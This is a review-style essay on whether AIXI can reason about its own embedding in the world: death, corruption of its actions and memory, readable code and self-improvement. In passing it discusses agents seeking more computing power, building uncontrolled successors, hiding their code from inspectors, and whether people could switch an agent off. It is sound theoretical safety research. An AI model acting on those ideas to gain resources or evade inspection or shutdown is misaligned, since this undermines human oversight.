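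Another commenter, lmm, asked why the agent would care. It would learn that destroying a certain building in New York makes its view of the city go black and stops its effectors there, while other evidence shows that the city carries on as before. It would still have to infer from the blank input that its goals will be harder to achieve. Itaibn0 replied that if the loss does not make its goals harder to achieve, a naturalized agent has no reason to care either. This step is easier for AIXI than for most agents, because its goal is reward and it can observe whether its rewards fall as it loses machines.

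AIXI would learn less from watching a separate twin be destroyed than from having part of its own input go blank, as in itaibn0's case. As cromulented pointed out, the twin's end is just another observation and doesn't stop the observer's own input. Itaibn0's argument has limits. It leaves out severed cables, which would split the agent into several. An AIXI on a single computer also has no spare processor to lose, though it can learn something from losing a camera or an arm.

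### Missing probability as the chance of death

AIXI's hypotheses are semimeasures, so the probabilities they give to the next percept can add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpreted the missing part as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. For a hypothesis $\nu$, a history $h$ and an action $a_t$, the chance of death at step $t$ is

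$$L_\nu(h,a_t) = 1-\sum_{e_t}\nu(e_t\mid h,a_t)$$

If no percept arrives, the policy has no new history to respond to, so the interaction ends. Semimeasures can express any sequence of death probabilities this way.

Martin and colleagues also defined death as a state that the agent can never leave and in which it receives the same percept forever. They proved that the two definitions are equivalent for a reward-maximizing agent, provided that the reward in the death state is 0. The proof adds a "death percept" to the environment and assigns it the missing probability. Because its reward is 0, the new percept adds nothing to the expected reward, and every policy keeps its old value. This confirms the specialist's point, but only if the fixed reward is 0. It also means that AIXI can take death into account without representing it explicitly.

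The result applies to a recursive version of AIXI's value, which counts each reward as it arrives. Hutter's original expectimax formula counts only histories that reach step $m$. If $m$ is 10, a history that ends after nine rewards of 1 is worth 9 in the recursive version and 0 in the original. In both versions, AIXI receives no reward after the history ends.

Death is always worth 0, so how attractive it is depends on the agent's other rewards. Adding the same number to every reward does not normally change what a reinforcement learner does, but Martin and colleagues proved that it can here. Their result covers an agent that already knows its environment and has at least one action whose value is not 0. Such an agent avoids any action that leads to certain death if its rewards are never negative, but takes one whenever it is available if its rewards are all negative.

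Suppose an agent has ten steps left, earns 0.5 at each step, and can choose to die at once. Its designers then subtract 1 from every reward.

| | Value of living | Value of dying | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 10 × 0.5 = 5 | 0 | Live |
| 1 subtracted from every reward, death still worth 0 | 10 × (−0.5) = −5 | 0 | Die |
| 1 subtracted from every reward, including those in an explicit death state | 10 × (−0.5) = −5 | 10 × (−1) = −10 | Live |

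Designers can therefore prevent the reversal by adding an explicit death state and shifting its reward with the others. Martin and colleagues also saw a possible use for the reversal: an agent with only negative rewards would destroy itself once it was competent enough, which might stop it before it improved itself enough to threaten people. They acknowledged that a suicidal agent would also be a safety risk.

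It is less clear that the missing probability has anything to do with death. AIXI uses semimeasures because no algorithm can separate the programs that make predictions forever from those that stop, so the mixture has to include both. Wyeth and Hutter describe the death interpretation as the mainstream view but know of no strong arguments that the missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of death. One alternative is normalization, which rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. If a hypothesis gives two possible percepts probabilities of 0.3 each, normalization raises both to 0.5, and the 0.4 that could have represented death disappears.

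The other alternative is their reading of the gap as ignorance, in which the agent assumes the worst continuation. When the lowest possible reward is 0, that continuation gives 0 forever, so the ignorance and death readings produce the same values. They differ once the designers subtract 1 from every reward. Under the ignorance reading, the agent then expects −1 at every step of the worst continuation, as in the last row of the table, and prefers to live. The suicidal behaviour therefore depends on reading the gap as death and doesn't follow from AIXI's hypotheses alone.

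### Confidence that grows with survival

AIXI can learn how dangerous its environment is only while it is alive. Martin and colleagues compare a risky environment with its normalized version, which behaves the same way except that the agent never dies. They prove that surviving never raises the weight of the risky hypothesis relative to the safe one, and lowers it whenever there was a real risk of death.

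For example, a robot might repeatedly cross a bridge that has a 1 in 10 chance of collapsing each time and destroying the robot. The hypothesis that the bridge is risky gives each safe crossing a probability of 0.9, while the hypothesis that it is safe gives a probability of 1. If the two start at even odds, the odds against the risky hypothesis are about 8 to 1 after 20 safe crossings and 194 to 1 after 50. Only a collapse could favour the risky hypothesis, but it would destroy the robot before the robot could update on it.

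AIXI's growing confidence is a defect only if its prior gave too much weight to the hypothesis that its hardware is exempt from the laws of physics. If Cyan is right that this exemption takes extra code, and the extra code is 20 bits long, the safe hypothesis starts about a million to one behind and becomes as likely as its rival only after 132 crossings. If the bridge really is that dangerous, the chance of surviving 132 crossings is only about one in a million, so a robot that had done so would have good reason to think that something was protecting it.

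Martin and colleagues prove that in a computable environment, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying approaches zero along the history it lives through, whatever the true risk. This applies only to the actions AIXI takes. In their example, one action is always safe and another amounts to jumping off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so it never sees evidence against the hypothesis that jumping is fatal. They write that it "learns that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal". The example shows that AIXI can keep believing the cliff is deadly without ever testing it, but not how AIXI comes to give that belief enough weight before its first visit to the cliff, which is the point Bensinger disputes.

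### Which of the claims survives

The claim about reward is false. AIXI's hypothesis class includes programs that stop producing output and programs that give a reward of 0 forever, and AIXI can prefer to avoid both.

The claim about representation is true only in a narrow sense. AIXI can represent a world in which the robot is in pieces and sends no percepts, but it cannot represent the indexical fact that its own thinking took place in that robot. It can therefore foresee everything about its death that affects its rewards without identifying the death as its own. This gap doesn't change the choice about the anvil for an agent that maximizes only reward, provided that the hypotheses that predict the loss of reward have enough weight.

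Neither Yudkowsky nor Bensinger proved the claim about behaviour. An AIXI that knows little about machines may drop the anvil, and an agent with negative rewards may do so deliberately. With non-negative rewards and some experience of damage, AIXI has a reason to refrain, though nobody has calculated how much experience it would need. Fox's entry also notes an argument that carefully redefining how AIXI behaves after actions it would not have chosen may solve the problem in practice. The remaining worry is that AIXI's prior may understate the risk of a fatal mistake, which AIXI cannot learn from once it has made it.

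## What AIXI makes of interference with its actions and memory

Most damage to a machine, unlike a falling anvil, leaves it running. A wire may come loose, heat may flip a bit in memory, or an engineer may tamper with the processor. AIXI could learn from such events because it still receives percepts afterwards. Many of them cause action corruption, in which the action carried out differs from the one the policy selected.

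The anonymous specialist who answered Bensinger thought AIXI could handle action corruption without any change to its definition. An environment altered so that action 1 has the effect of action 2 from step 718 onwards is another environment, and AIXI's hypothesis class already contains it if the alteration is computable. AIXI might choose to stretch out its left arm, see the right arm move, and give more weight to hypotheses that predict this. The specialist said the same of computable changes to AIXI's sensors. AIXI could not understand an incomputable change, but neither could any computable agent.

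### Faults before and after the choice

This reply works for faults that come after the choice, such as a motor wired backwards. AIXI's history then contains the action it chose, and its percepts show what happened instead. The specialist assumed that AIXI's policy, once fixed at the start, would keep choosing correctly. But a fault in the processor or memory can change the choice itself. The history then contains the wrong action, with no sign that AIXI would not have chosen it.

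Nate Soares, a MIRI researcher, pressed this second case in *Failures of an Embodied AIXI* (2014). He argued that AIXI assumes it will go on being AIXI, an assumption built into the inner "max" operations of the expectimax formula. In the discussion under the essay, he imagined a cosmic ray flipping bits in the memory that holds AIXItl's induction program. AIXItl might notice that the contents of this memory match its calculations, but it would not expect a change in the memory to change the calculations, so it "wouldn't pay a penny" to prevent the damage. It might still learn to avoid cosmic rays if lower rewards always followed them, but Soares thought that would be a coincidence and would not happen in every situation.

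Cyan, who had long defended AIXI's ability to learn about its own hardware, came to accept part of this. A program can predict the voltages on AIXI's input wire by simulating a whole laboratory, including the electronics that run AIXI. But the program gets the voltages on the output wire from the actions that AIXI feeds into it, so the output wire would still carry AIXI's choices even if a simulated laser cut the simulated processor in half. Cyan called this the Cartesian boundary.

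The boundary is not absolute, because AIXI's class also contains programs like V_V's, which stop using AIXI's actions after a certain step. But when the damage affects the choice itself, AIXI has no way to recognize the evidence for these programs.

### A robot in a radioactive room

Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, illustrates the problem with a robot that cleans up the site of a nuclear disaster, an example suggested by Samuel Alexander. In some rooms, radiation flips bits in the robot's hardware and makes it misbehave. AIXI would never learn to avoid these rooms and would keep going back in, planning to "just behave properly" this time. Wyeth explains that for AIXI "deliberation crowds out prediction", meaning that it plans its later actions without estimating how likely it is to carry them out.

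A numerical example shows how the evidence misleads the robot. Suppose careful work in the radioactive room earns a reward of 1 per shift and smashing the equipment earns 0. Whenever the robot's policy selects careful work there, radiation has an even chance of changing the action to smashing. A clean room always earns 0.6 per shift. The radioactive room averages only 0.5, so the robot should prefer the clean one. During training, engineers send the robot into the radioactive room for ten shifts, and it smashes the equipment in five of them.

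AIXI compares the hypothesis that the environment always carries out AIXI's actions with the hypothesis that it turns half of the careful ones into smashing. AIXI's history lists what the robot actually did, five shifts of careful work and five of smashing, and the percepts match the listed action every time. The ten outcomes therefore have a probability of 1 under the first hypothesis. Under the second, each of the five careful actions listed had a one-in-two chance of turning into smashing, and none did, so the probability is only 1/32. Ten shifts of malfunction have raised the odds in favour of reliable control by a factor of 32. AIXI expects a reward of 1 from the radioactive room and goes back in.

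### Two ways to continue after an action AIXI would not have taken

In 2024, Wyeth traced this behaviour to a gap in AIXI's definition. Without interference, AIXI's history contains only actions it would have chosen, so the definition doesn't specify what it should do after any other action.

The usual way to fill the gap is to take the past actions as given and choose the best next action, as the expectimax formula does. Wyeth compares this to AIXI watching a friend play a video game badly and then taking over the controller. The friend's mistakes aren't evidence about the game's rules.

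Wyeth and Hutter devised another extension, which keeps the percepts but recomputes the actions. For a sequence of percepts $e$, define the action that AIXI would have taken at step $t$ as

$$a^{*}_t(e) = \pi_{\text{AIXI}}\big(a^{*}_1(e)\,e_1\;\ldots\;a^{*}_{t-1}(e)\,e_{t-1}\big)$$

The agent starts by calculating AIXI's first action, which depends on no history. It adds the first percept, calculates what AIXI would have done next, and repeats this up to the present. It then takes the action AIXI would take after this reconstructed history, even if the actual actions were different. It treats any mismatch between the reconstructed actions and the observed results as a fact about the environment. Wyeth later named this version hardened AIXI, after the practice of hardening electronics against radiation.

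The robot's reconstructed history contains ten careful actions, since careful work was the better choice in every shift. The hypothesis of reliable control assigns zero probability to smashed equipment after a careful action, so the first accident rules it out. The hypothesis of corruption assigns each of the ten outcomes a probability of 1/2, so they don't rule it out. Hardened AIXI now expects 0.5 from the radioactive room and prefers the clean one. It can also cope with a fault that always swaps two actions, by choosing one when it wants the other.

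### The equivalence theorem

Wyeth proved a general result about hardened AIXI. Let $a_t$ be the action the policy chooses and $a'_t$ the action carried out. The corruption function $f(a'_t\mid a'_{<t}\,a_t,\,e_{<t})$ is the probability of $a'_t$ given $a_t$, the earlier actions carried out, $a'_{<t}$, and the earlier percepts, $e_{<t}$. In the radioactive room, the probability of smashing is 1/2 when the policy chooses careful work.

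One can count the corruption as part of the agent. The corrupted policy $f\circ\pi$ is

$$(f\circ\pi)(a'_t\mid a'e_{<t}) = \sum_{a_t} f(a'_t\mid a'_{<t}\,a_t,\,e_{<t})\;\pi(a_t\mid a'e_{<t})$$

This adds up all the ways in which the policy could choose some action and the corruption turn it into $a'_t$. One can also count the corruption as part of the world. For an environment $\mu$, the extended environment $\mu_f$ is

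$$\mu_f(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) = \sum_{a'_{1:t}} \mu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a'_{1:t})\prod_{i=1}^{t} f(a'_i\mid a'_{<i}\,a_i,\,e_{<i})$$

Here the agent sends in its chosen actions, $f$ turns them into other actions out of its sight, and $\mu$ responds to those.

Write $\pi_{\text{off}}$ for hardened AIXI, and write a policy as a superscript on an environment for the probabilities that arise when the two interact. The theorem states that

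$$\sum_{a'_{1:t}} \mu^{f\circ\pi_{\text{off}}}(a'e_{1:t}) = (\mu_f)^{\pi_{\text{AIXI}}}(a^{*}(e)\,e_{1:t})$$

On the left, interference corrupts hardened AIXI's choices in the ordinary world $\mu$. On the right, nothing interferes with AIXI, but it acts in the extended world $\mu_f$. Both cases produce the same percepts with the same probabilities, and since percepts include rewards, the expected reward is also the same. In the example, when AIXI intends to work carefully for a shift, its chance of earning 1 is 1/2 in either case.

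In the proof, hardened AIXI's choice at each step depends only on the percepts, because it ignores the actions carried out. The probability of a particular series of actions and percepts is therefore a product of terms from $\mu$ and $f$, and summing over the actions gives the definition of $\mu_f$.

If $f$ is computable and AIXI's class contains $\mu$, the class also contains $\mu_f$. The specialist's argument therefore also applies to interference with the choice, provided the agent reconstructs its past actions. Wyeth takes the theorem to mean that hardened AIXI deals with computable corruption optimally. That is true in the usual sense of optimality for AIXI, which is optimality on average under its prior. But a version of the theorem holds for every deterministic policy, good or bad, so it cannot show that AIXI's prior gives $\mu_f$ enough weight before the damage is serious.

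Hardened AIXI also discards the record of what it actually did. Wyeth compensates by assuming that the percepts contain an image of each action, as if AIXI could see itself in a mirror. The agent can then use its percepts to tell which action was carried out and compare it with the action it reconstructs.

### The limits of hardened AIXI

Wyeth's case for hardened AIXI depends on guided early training. Engineers teach the agent about the outside world and tamper with its hardware without doing lasting harm before they give it powerful actuators. The agent sees small physical changes corrupt its actions, so it can infer that a falling anvil would corrupt them permanently. An agent that suffers serious damage before seeing these smaller changes lacks the evidence to make that inference.

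The agent must also be close to ideal, because a real machine can only approximate the actions it is meant to reconstruct. If such a machine gains computing power, it will find better actions for its past situations than the ones it took, and it may count its earlier mistakes as corruption. It might then conclude that computing power reduces corruption and try to acquire more. Wyeth thought this possible but could not prove it.

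Hardened AIXI can learn from interference only when it observes the effects. Wyeth doubted that it could infer that it might be part of the world just from seeing that computers exist, but could not think of a case where this would matter in practice. Wyeth has since argued that an agent that predicts its own actions can learn about corruption without the reconstruction, though such agents have their own difficulties.

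Lasting damage to memory is harder to fit into the theorem. The corruption function changes the chosen action, but the next reconstruction must still start from the correct percepts and run the correct program. If a cosmic ray permanently alters the stored percepts, every later choice is the one AIXI would make with a false memory. To describe these choices, $f$ would have to compute AIXI's policy, which no computer can do. A commenter under Soares's essay had already noticed that a program in AIXI's class can transform AIXI's output but cannot substitute the actions of a modified, incomputable AIXI. The theorem still holds for such an $f$, but AIXI's class need not contain the extended environment. Soares's example therefore remains a problem when the damage lasts, though not when it spoils a single action.

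In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring (2012) drop the assumption of perfect memory. They treat the agent's memory as part of the environment, which can therefore modify it, and show that in some environments only an agent that behaves randomly can be optimal. For example, suppose the environment wipes the agent's memory after every action and gives a reward only when two actions in a row differ. An agent with a perfect memory could alternate, but a deterministic agent whose memory is wiped faces the same blank memory each time, so it repeats itself and gets no reward. An agent that flips a coin gets the reward half the time.

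### Would AIXI conclude that its actions have no effect?

Soares feared that AIXI would be too confident in its control over its actions. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had earlier raised the opposite worry in *AIXI and Existential Despair* (2011). He predicted that a physical approximation of AIXI would learn physics, come to doubt that its decisions affect anything, and begin to behave erratically.

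Christiano imagines an agent, A, running on a computer in an indestructible box with one input wire and one output wire. The universe outside follows simple laws that A can infer. Once A has a description of the universe, it takes another 10,000 bits to specify the signals on the two wires. Several models then fit A's experience:

| | What happens to A's outputs | What A receives |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | They set the signals on the output wire | The signals on the input wire |
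| Model 2 | The model ignores them, and physics alone determines the signals on the output wire | The signals on the input wire |
| Model 3 | The model ignores them unless A outputs one particular string of 19 bits | The signals on the input wire, plus a large reward after that string |

Model 2 predicts everything that Model 1 predicts, because the physical universe includes the computer that produces A's outputs. Model 2 doesn't have to specify how A's outputs take control of a wire, and Christiano estimates that this makes it about 10,000 bits shorter than Model 1. A would therefore give Model 2 almost all the weight.

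Model 2 makes no difference to A's choice, because under it every action leads to the same result. The choice depends on the remaining models, and many strange ones are much shorter than Model 1. If Model 3 is 100 bits longer than Model 2, it is still 9,900 bits shorter than Model 1 and starts with $2^{9900}$ times Model 1's weight. A would output the string to see whether the reward arrived. When it didn't, A would move on to the next string.

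Wyeth gave two replies. The first is that the possibility of having no control should cancel out of the calculation. If AIXI gives a 99% chance to a model in which nothing it does matters, the other 1% still determines which action is best. An early commenter on Christiano's essay had made the same point, and Christiano answered that it leaves models like Model 3 in place. Another commenter suggested that these cancel too, because for every model that adds reward after some string, an equally complex one subtracts it. Christiano had called such a cancellation possible but "outlandishly unlikely" in the essay. It would have to be almost perfect, because if one program in a pair is a single bit longer than the other, half the influence of the shorter one remains, and that could still outweigh Model 1. Wyeth's first reply therefore deals with Model 2 but not with erratic behaviour.

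Wyeth also replies that Christiano misdescribes how AIXI weighs hypotheses. AIXI's hypotheses receive its actions as inputs and do not have to explain them. As long as the movements AIXI sees match the actions it chose, those actions explain the movements perfectly, and Wyeth considers this explanation simpler than any physical one.

Being given A's actions does not cancel Christiano's 10,000 bits, because Model 1 must still specify where the actions enter the world. But it helps Model 1 whenever physics leaves A's behaviour uncertain. Suppose A chooses at each step to move its arm left or right, and sees it move that way. If Model 2 can give the observed movement a probability of only 1/2, while Model 1 gives it a probability of 1, the odds favouring Model 1 over Model 2 double at every step. After 10,000 steps Model 1 has made up the difference, and after another 20 it leads by about a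 million to one. Model 3 falls behind in the same way, because it relies on the same physics.

The strength of Wyeth's reply therefore depends on how well a short program can predict A. If A is exactly AIXI, no program in its class can compute all its actions. A commenter made this objection, and Christiano answered that people can't model themselves either, yet they believe that their behaviour follows from physical law. But AIXI weighs programs by the probabilities they assign to percepts, and a program with only a rough model of A loses weight whenever it leaves A's next action uncertain. If A is a computable approximation in a fully predictable universe, as in Christiano's example, Model 2 loses no weight this way and Wyeth's reply fails.

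Christiano saw that an approximation might escape for another reason. It can't simulate the universe that contains it, so it can check Model 2 against only a few of its outputs, but it can easily check Model 1. He did not think designers should count on this. A sensible reasoner would accept that Model 2 might be exactly right without checking every output. An agent that could watch its own hardware would also see the physical causes of its output signals, and Model 1 would then explain little that Model 2 did not.

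Wyeth expects hardened AIXI to learn when its actions explain its body's movements and when the physics of its hardware does. While engineers interfere with the hardware, the reconstructed actions fail to predict the movements, and hypotheses about the hardware's physics gain weight. The rest of the time, the reconstructed actions predict the movements with certainty, which a physical model of such a complicated machine is unlikely to do. A single hypothesis can combine both explanations, so the agent expects to control its body only when it does.

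## When others can read the agent's code, and when it could rewrite itself

Just as radiation and loose wires affect an agent without going through its percepts, an agent can affect the world without going through its actions. Its code sits in a memory that others may be able to read, and its processor gives off heat. The main argument of Soares's *Failures of an Embodied AIXI* is about such effects. He described games in which an agent's reward depends on its code or temperature as well as on its actions.

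### The precommitment game

The first game takes place in Botworld, a toy universe of grid cells and programmable robots. *Exploring Botworld* recommends it for working out odd situations in which different agents may run into trouble. One robot, Rob, starts in the left cell, its home, with cargo worth $1. Another, Omega, starts in the right cell with cargo worth $100 and shields that Rob can't break in time. After five steps, Rob scores the value of everything that robots in the left cell are holding, provided Rob is there too.

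Omega will trade its cargo for Rob's, but only if Rob has committed itself beforehand to handing over the $1. Omega's program is too simple to simulate Rob's, so it reads the first eight memory registers of Rob's machine. Besides the input and output, these must hold a loop that waits for the next step, an instruction that then issues the command to drop the cargo, and another waiting loop. After that, Rob may run whatever it likes. This test rejects some honest traders whose programs look different, but no cheat can pass it. To win, Rob must do the following, one step at a time:

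1. Move right, into Omega's cell.
2. Put the required contents in its first eight registers and wait.
3. Drop the $1 cargo, while Omega drops the $100 cargo.
4. Pick up the $100 cargo.
5. Move left, back home.

Soares supplied a short fixed program that does this. It isn't intelligent and would be useless in any other game. He then supposed that Rob's machine runs AIXItl, which reads its percepts from the input register and writes one command to the output register at each step. Rob's memory carries over between rounds, and the game repeats as often as necessary for AIXItl to learn the rules.

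AIXItl still never gets the $100. None of the commands it can output changes the registers that hold its own program, so Omega finds AIXItl's code where the waiting loop should be. This would happen even if AIXItl knew exactly what Omega checks. At best it keeps its own $1. Soares argued that the full, uncomputable AIXI would fail in the same way in a version of Botworld that could run it.

He was disputing the claim that AIXItl is superior to every other agent with the same limits on program length and running time. In Hutter's framework, two programs that output the same commands always earn the same reward. But in Botworld, AIXItl could output the same five commands as the short program and Omega would still refuse to trade.

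One commenter objected that the game tests the robot's wiring and not AIXItl's intelligence. Any robot that runs AIXItl needs a part that turns outputs into movements, and if that part could not carry out the command to move right, no program could win, however intelligent. The objection is a good one, because even an agent that fully understood that it was a program in Rob's registers would lose if it could write only to the output register. The game is therefore evidence that AIXItl's optimality depends on its actions being the only thing about it that matters, not that AIXItl lacks self-knowledge. Soares replied that he had claimed only the first of these, and that the optimality fails however the robot is wired.

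### Wiring the output to the program registers

An obvious repair is to connect AIXItl's output to the program registers, so that its action is a new program for Rob. Soares agreed that an AIXItl outside Botworld could win this way, but one inside Rob's machine would overwrite itself with its first action. Whatever ran next might not be AIXItl, and the theorems about AIXItl assume that it makes every later choice. One theorem is that its model of the environment becomes more accurate with more data, but the new program might not have a model at all. Soares thought that someone might be able to train a variant that behaves like AIXItl most of the time and still wins, though he did not know how.

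Alex Mennen expected the rewired agent to do very badly. It would start with no knowledge of how to rewrite itself, so its first replacement would almost certainly be useless. Mennen blamed this on ignorance, not dualism, because any agent without detailed knowledge of its environment would have the same problem. Soares's short program wins because its author knew the rules. Mennen thought a learning agent could win only if it was unlikely to ruin itself by accident before it had time to learn. As with the anvil, the agent needs experience of a mistake that it can make only once.

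Another commenter proposed a backup. AIXItl would run on a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside Rob's real one, under the control of an outer program:

1. The outer program gives AIXItl the current contents of Rob's machine as its percept.
2. AIXItl outputs a complete program for Rob.
3. The outer program saves a copy of the current state, including AIXItl, where the new program can't alter it.
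4. Rob runs the new program, which is written in a language whose programs always stop eventually.
5. The outer program restores AIXItl from the copy.

With this design, AIXItl could put the required contents in the first eight registers. Omega's rules allow the backup, because Omega ignores the later registers and lets Rob run anything after the second waiting loop. AIXItl could therefore win once it had learned the rules. As long as nothing interfered with the backup, it would also make every choice itself, as Hutter's theorems require.

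The commenter admitted that AIXItl would still not know that the robot was running AIXItl, would not understand that it might die, and would have no control over the backup. An example that Soares had sketched before the essay shows how the backup could matter. A robot with a valuable item comes to the player's home cell only if it inspects the player's code and finds exactly the smallest program that never does anything. If the inspection covers the whole machine, a backup anywhere in it would make the player fail the test, but without the backup AIXItl would be gone for good. Designers can extend AIXItl's actions to more of the hardware, but the part that chooses those actions has to survive somewhere.

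Soares granted that a variant with access to its own program could probably be made useful, but he considered this a backwards way to study self-modification when researchers could use a model designed for the purpose.

### The Heating Up game

Omega's demand for particular register contents is peculiar, and Soares wanted an example in which nobody reads code. In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015), an agent faces a box of ten prizes. Action P takes one prize. Action X takes all ten, but the agent must first reverse a hash, which requires a very long calculation. The box also contains a thermometer, and if the agent gets too hot, the box destroys the prizes. The reward is 1 for P and 10 for X if the agent stays cool, and 0 for either if it doesn't.

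Soares argues that Hutter's framework cannot express this game. His argument concerns the Legg-Hutter measure of intelligence, which AIXI is designed to maximize:

$$LH(A)=\sum_{M}2^{-|M|}\,R_M(A)$$

Here $M$ is a program for an environment, $|M|$ is its length in bits, and $R_M(A)$ is the total reward that agent $A$ earns in it. The reward depends only on the symbols that the agent and the environment exchange. Suppose two agents both choose X and output the correct answer, but one has the answer stored in memory and the other calculates it. If they also behave alike everywhere else, the measure gives them the same score, even though the first gets ten prizes and the second gets none. Scoring them correctly would require locating each agent's hardware in the environment and working out what it could have done without overheating. Soares notes that researchers do not yet understand what "could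 have done" means for a deterministic machine in a deterministic world.

AIXItl would do badly even if it chose P, because it searches through an enormous number of programs before every action and can't suspend the search. In the 2014 version of the game, Rob and Omega get 2 each if both cooperate, but Omega defects whenever Rob heats up, which leaves each with 1. A commenter suggested that Rob could run hot in every round while usually cooperating, so that Omega could learn nothing from its temperature. Soares answered that his Omega defects against any hot machine, and that an ideal agent should be able to win against such an opponent.

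Wyeth does not think the example is good. If an approximation of AIXI controls which calculations its hardware runs, it will learn their consequences, including a ruined box. If it has no such control, the game is unfair, though with enough experience the approximation could still predict that it will heat up. This reply covers the calculations the approximation can choose, but the process of choosing them also gives off heat, and in AIXItl that process is the huge search.

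Ordinary actions may help with this remaining heat. One commenter on Soares's essay argued that people can't will their brains to stop producing heat. Another disputed this, and added that people could also cool themselves in an ice bath. An AIXItl with a mechanical arm could similarly learn to switch on a fan, without knowing that it was cooling itself. Wyeth suggests a harder version of the game in which the heat makes the agent take actions it didn't intend. AIXI would then fail for the same reason as the cleaning robot in the radioactive room.

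### How much does readable code matter?

Wyeth thinks critics give these cases too much attention, because they occur "approximately never in practice". No program can compute the full AIXI, so it has no code for anyone to read, and what happens to an approximation depends on how its designers built it. People would also do badly in such cases. If a doctor treated only patients whose brain scans showed a certain pattern, most patients could not produce it, and could at best turn their attention to certain kinds of thought.

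Wyeth proposed giving an approximation of AIXI a similar ability. An inner program would choose which calculations an outer program performs and would observe the results along with its ordinary percepts. The parts of such a design could work against each other, a problem that *Embedded Agency* (2019) counts among the basic difficulties for agents inside their world. In a related design, AIXI would send a few bits of advice to a more limited reasoner. Wyeth later lost interest in that design because AIXI has so much computing power that there was little left to study.

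Soares had already rejected the comparison with people. He thought an ideal agent should win the Heating Up game whether or not a person could.

Wyeth recommends ordinary security and cryptography against hostile readers. An AI could keep its code secret or build a successor that nobody can exploit. Wyeth also observes that it is usually very hard to find out what a program will do without running it, so someone who wants to predict an agent will usually run a copy. Wyeth tentatively suggests that an agent that can't tell whether it is the copy has a reason to behave well either way. This argument works only if the agent's goal includes what happens outside the simulation. AIXI maximizes its own reward signal, so a copy whose simulation is about to end would gain nothing from a good deal for the original.

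When others judge an agent by its code rather than its choices, Wyeth regards the problem as one of engineering. The designers have to find a program that suits a particular environment, and they can't identify it from a general theory of good decisions. Suppose one inspector rewards only programs that leave a certain register empty, and another rewards only programs that fill it. No program that keeps the register in one state can get both rewards, and better reasoning about actions would not change that.

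Soares acknowledged that one can always construct a game to punish a particular agent, but argued that the precommitment game doesn't single out AIXItl. Omega's demand also has a sensible purpose, since the eight registers are evidence of what Rob will do next. The secrecy Wyeth advises protects an agent from exploitation, but an agent that hides its code from Omega loses the trade.

The claim that such cases are rare is plausible for people, because nobody can read a brain well enough to check a promise. It is less plausible for software, because a program's developers normally have its code, and so does every copy of it. Wyeth expects that an agent able to learn from its own actions would play differently against copies of itself. But having a program's code doesn't guarantee being able to predict what it will do, as Wyeth's point about running programs implies. Omega can rely on Rob's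 promise only because its form is simple enough for a tiny program to check. How often real agents will meet such an Omega depends on whether people build agents that can make checkable promises, and neither Soares nor Wyeth offers evidence about that.

### The charge that AIXI cannot improve itself

Bensinger listed a lack of self-improvement among the signs of AIXI's Cartesianism, and Soares made the charge more specific. An AI that made itself more and more intelligent would have to acquire computing resources and redesign its own architecture while keeping its goals stable. AIXI's definition cannot describe these changes, because it assumes that the same formula will determine every future choice.

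Soares argued that AIXI is a poor model for studying real agents because they may need to modify themselves, either to become smarter or to make a trade like Omega's. He did not think that AIXI itself needs to become smarter. Wyeth agrees that AIXI is not a model of self-improving AI. An agent with unlimited computing power would not even need to use a calculator or a scratchpad. Wyeth suggests thinking of self-improvement as a way to turn a weak approximation of AIXI into a better one. AIXI would then describe what the process is heading towards, but not how an agent gets there or whether it keeps its goals along the way.

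Soares and Wyeth disagree about how much the omission matters. Soares considered self-modification a central problem for safe AI. Wyeth thinks the main obstacle is building even a modestly superhuman agent with human values, and doubts that researchers need to deal with repeated self-improvement in systems below human level. A commenter replied that this leaves out systems at about human level, which could edit their own internals precisely and test each change on a copy first, and that teams of artificial engineers could also design their own successors.

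To help delay self-improving AI, Wyeth hopes to prove that direct approximations of AIXI cannot improve themselves. A commenter on Soares's essay had likewise seen AIXI's supposed failures as a safety advantage, comparing them to a nuclear reactor's failure to be a bomb. Such a proof would be less reassuring if it covered only changes to the agent's own code, because the agent could still write a more capable successor for another machine. A dualist agent can predict the effects of writing that program, as with any ordinary action, and need not regard the successor as a new version of itself. Wyeth considers it conceivable that AI systems far more intelligent than people will automate the construction of embedded successors.

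## The defence that the boundary is harmless or unavoidable

A model can contain a false assumption and still give the right answers. Ignoring the air barely changes the calculated time for a stone to fall from a roof, but it makes the same calculation badly wrong for a feather. An idealization is harmless if removing the false assumption would not change the conclusions that people draw from the model. The same assumption can therefore be harmless for one use of the model and damaging for another.

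AIXI's boundary easily passes this test for some purposes. A chess program loses nothing by treating itself as separate from the board, since no move can alter its processor. Meulemans and colleagues accept the separation for ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a single agent learns from rewards, but not for worlds that may contain other agents like AIXI. In contrast, *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) lists several conditions a model must meet to be informative about whether AI could cause human extinction, and one is that the agent is embedded in its environment. For instance, a model in which nothing can affect the agent's hardware could not show whether people could switch it off.

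Bennett (2023) objects to the idealization more generally, calling it "computational dualism". The behaviour of software depends on the hardware that interprets it, so Bennett rejects claims about how a superintelligent program would behave in the abstract and proposes a formalism in which cognition is part of the environment. A version of this objection applies to AIXI, because its choices depend on the universal machine that interprets its hypotheses. But that would be true even if AIXI really stood outside the world, so this version counts against AIXI as an objective standard, not against the boundary.

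### People who believed in souls

According to Wyeth, Hutter has always insisted that AIXI would not drop an anvil on its head. People historically believed in a soul separate from the body, and they mostly managed fine.

A commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* who had discussed the matter with Hutter described how AIXI could come to model its own hardware. When people write on paper, they see both the words and their own hand holding the pen. AIXI's camera would likewise show it its actions being carried out. AIXI doesn't try to predict its actions, but it does predict what the camera will show of their results, and this would lead it to a model of its hardware, except for the part that produces and stores the actions. Another of the three anonymous AIXI specialists expected this model to become good enough for AIXI to think about modifying itself, and noted that children also begin with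 an egocentric view and slowly learn that a third-person view is more useful.

For arms, wheels and cameras, a model learned by watching may be all an agent needs, and the boundary is then harmless. The commenter's exception for the processor and memory is important because damage there can change the choice itself. Wyeth and Hutter disagreed about AIXI's prospects for some time before they found that they had different definitions of how AIXI behaves after an action it would not have chosen. Under the usual definition, AIXI can't learn from a corrupted choice, while hardened AIXI can.

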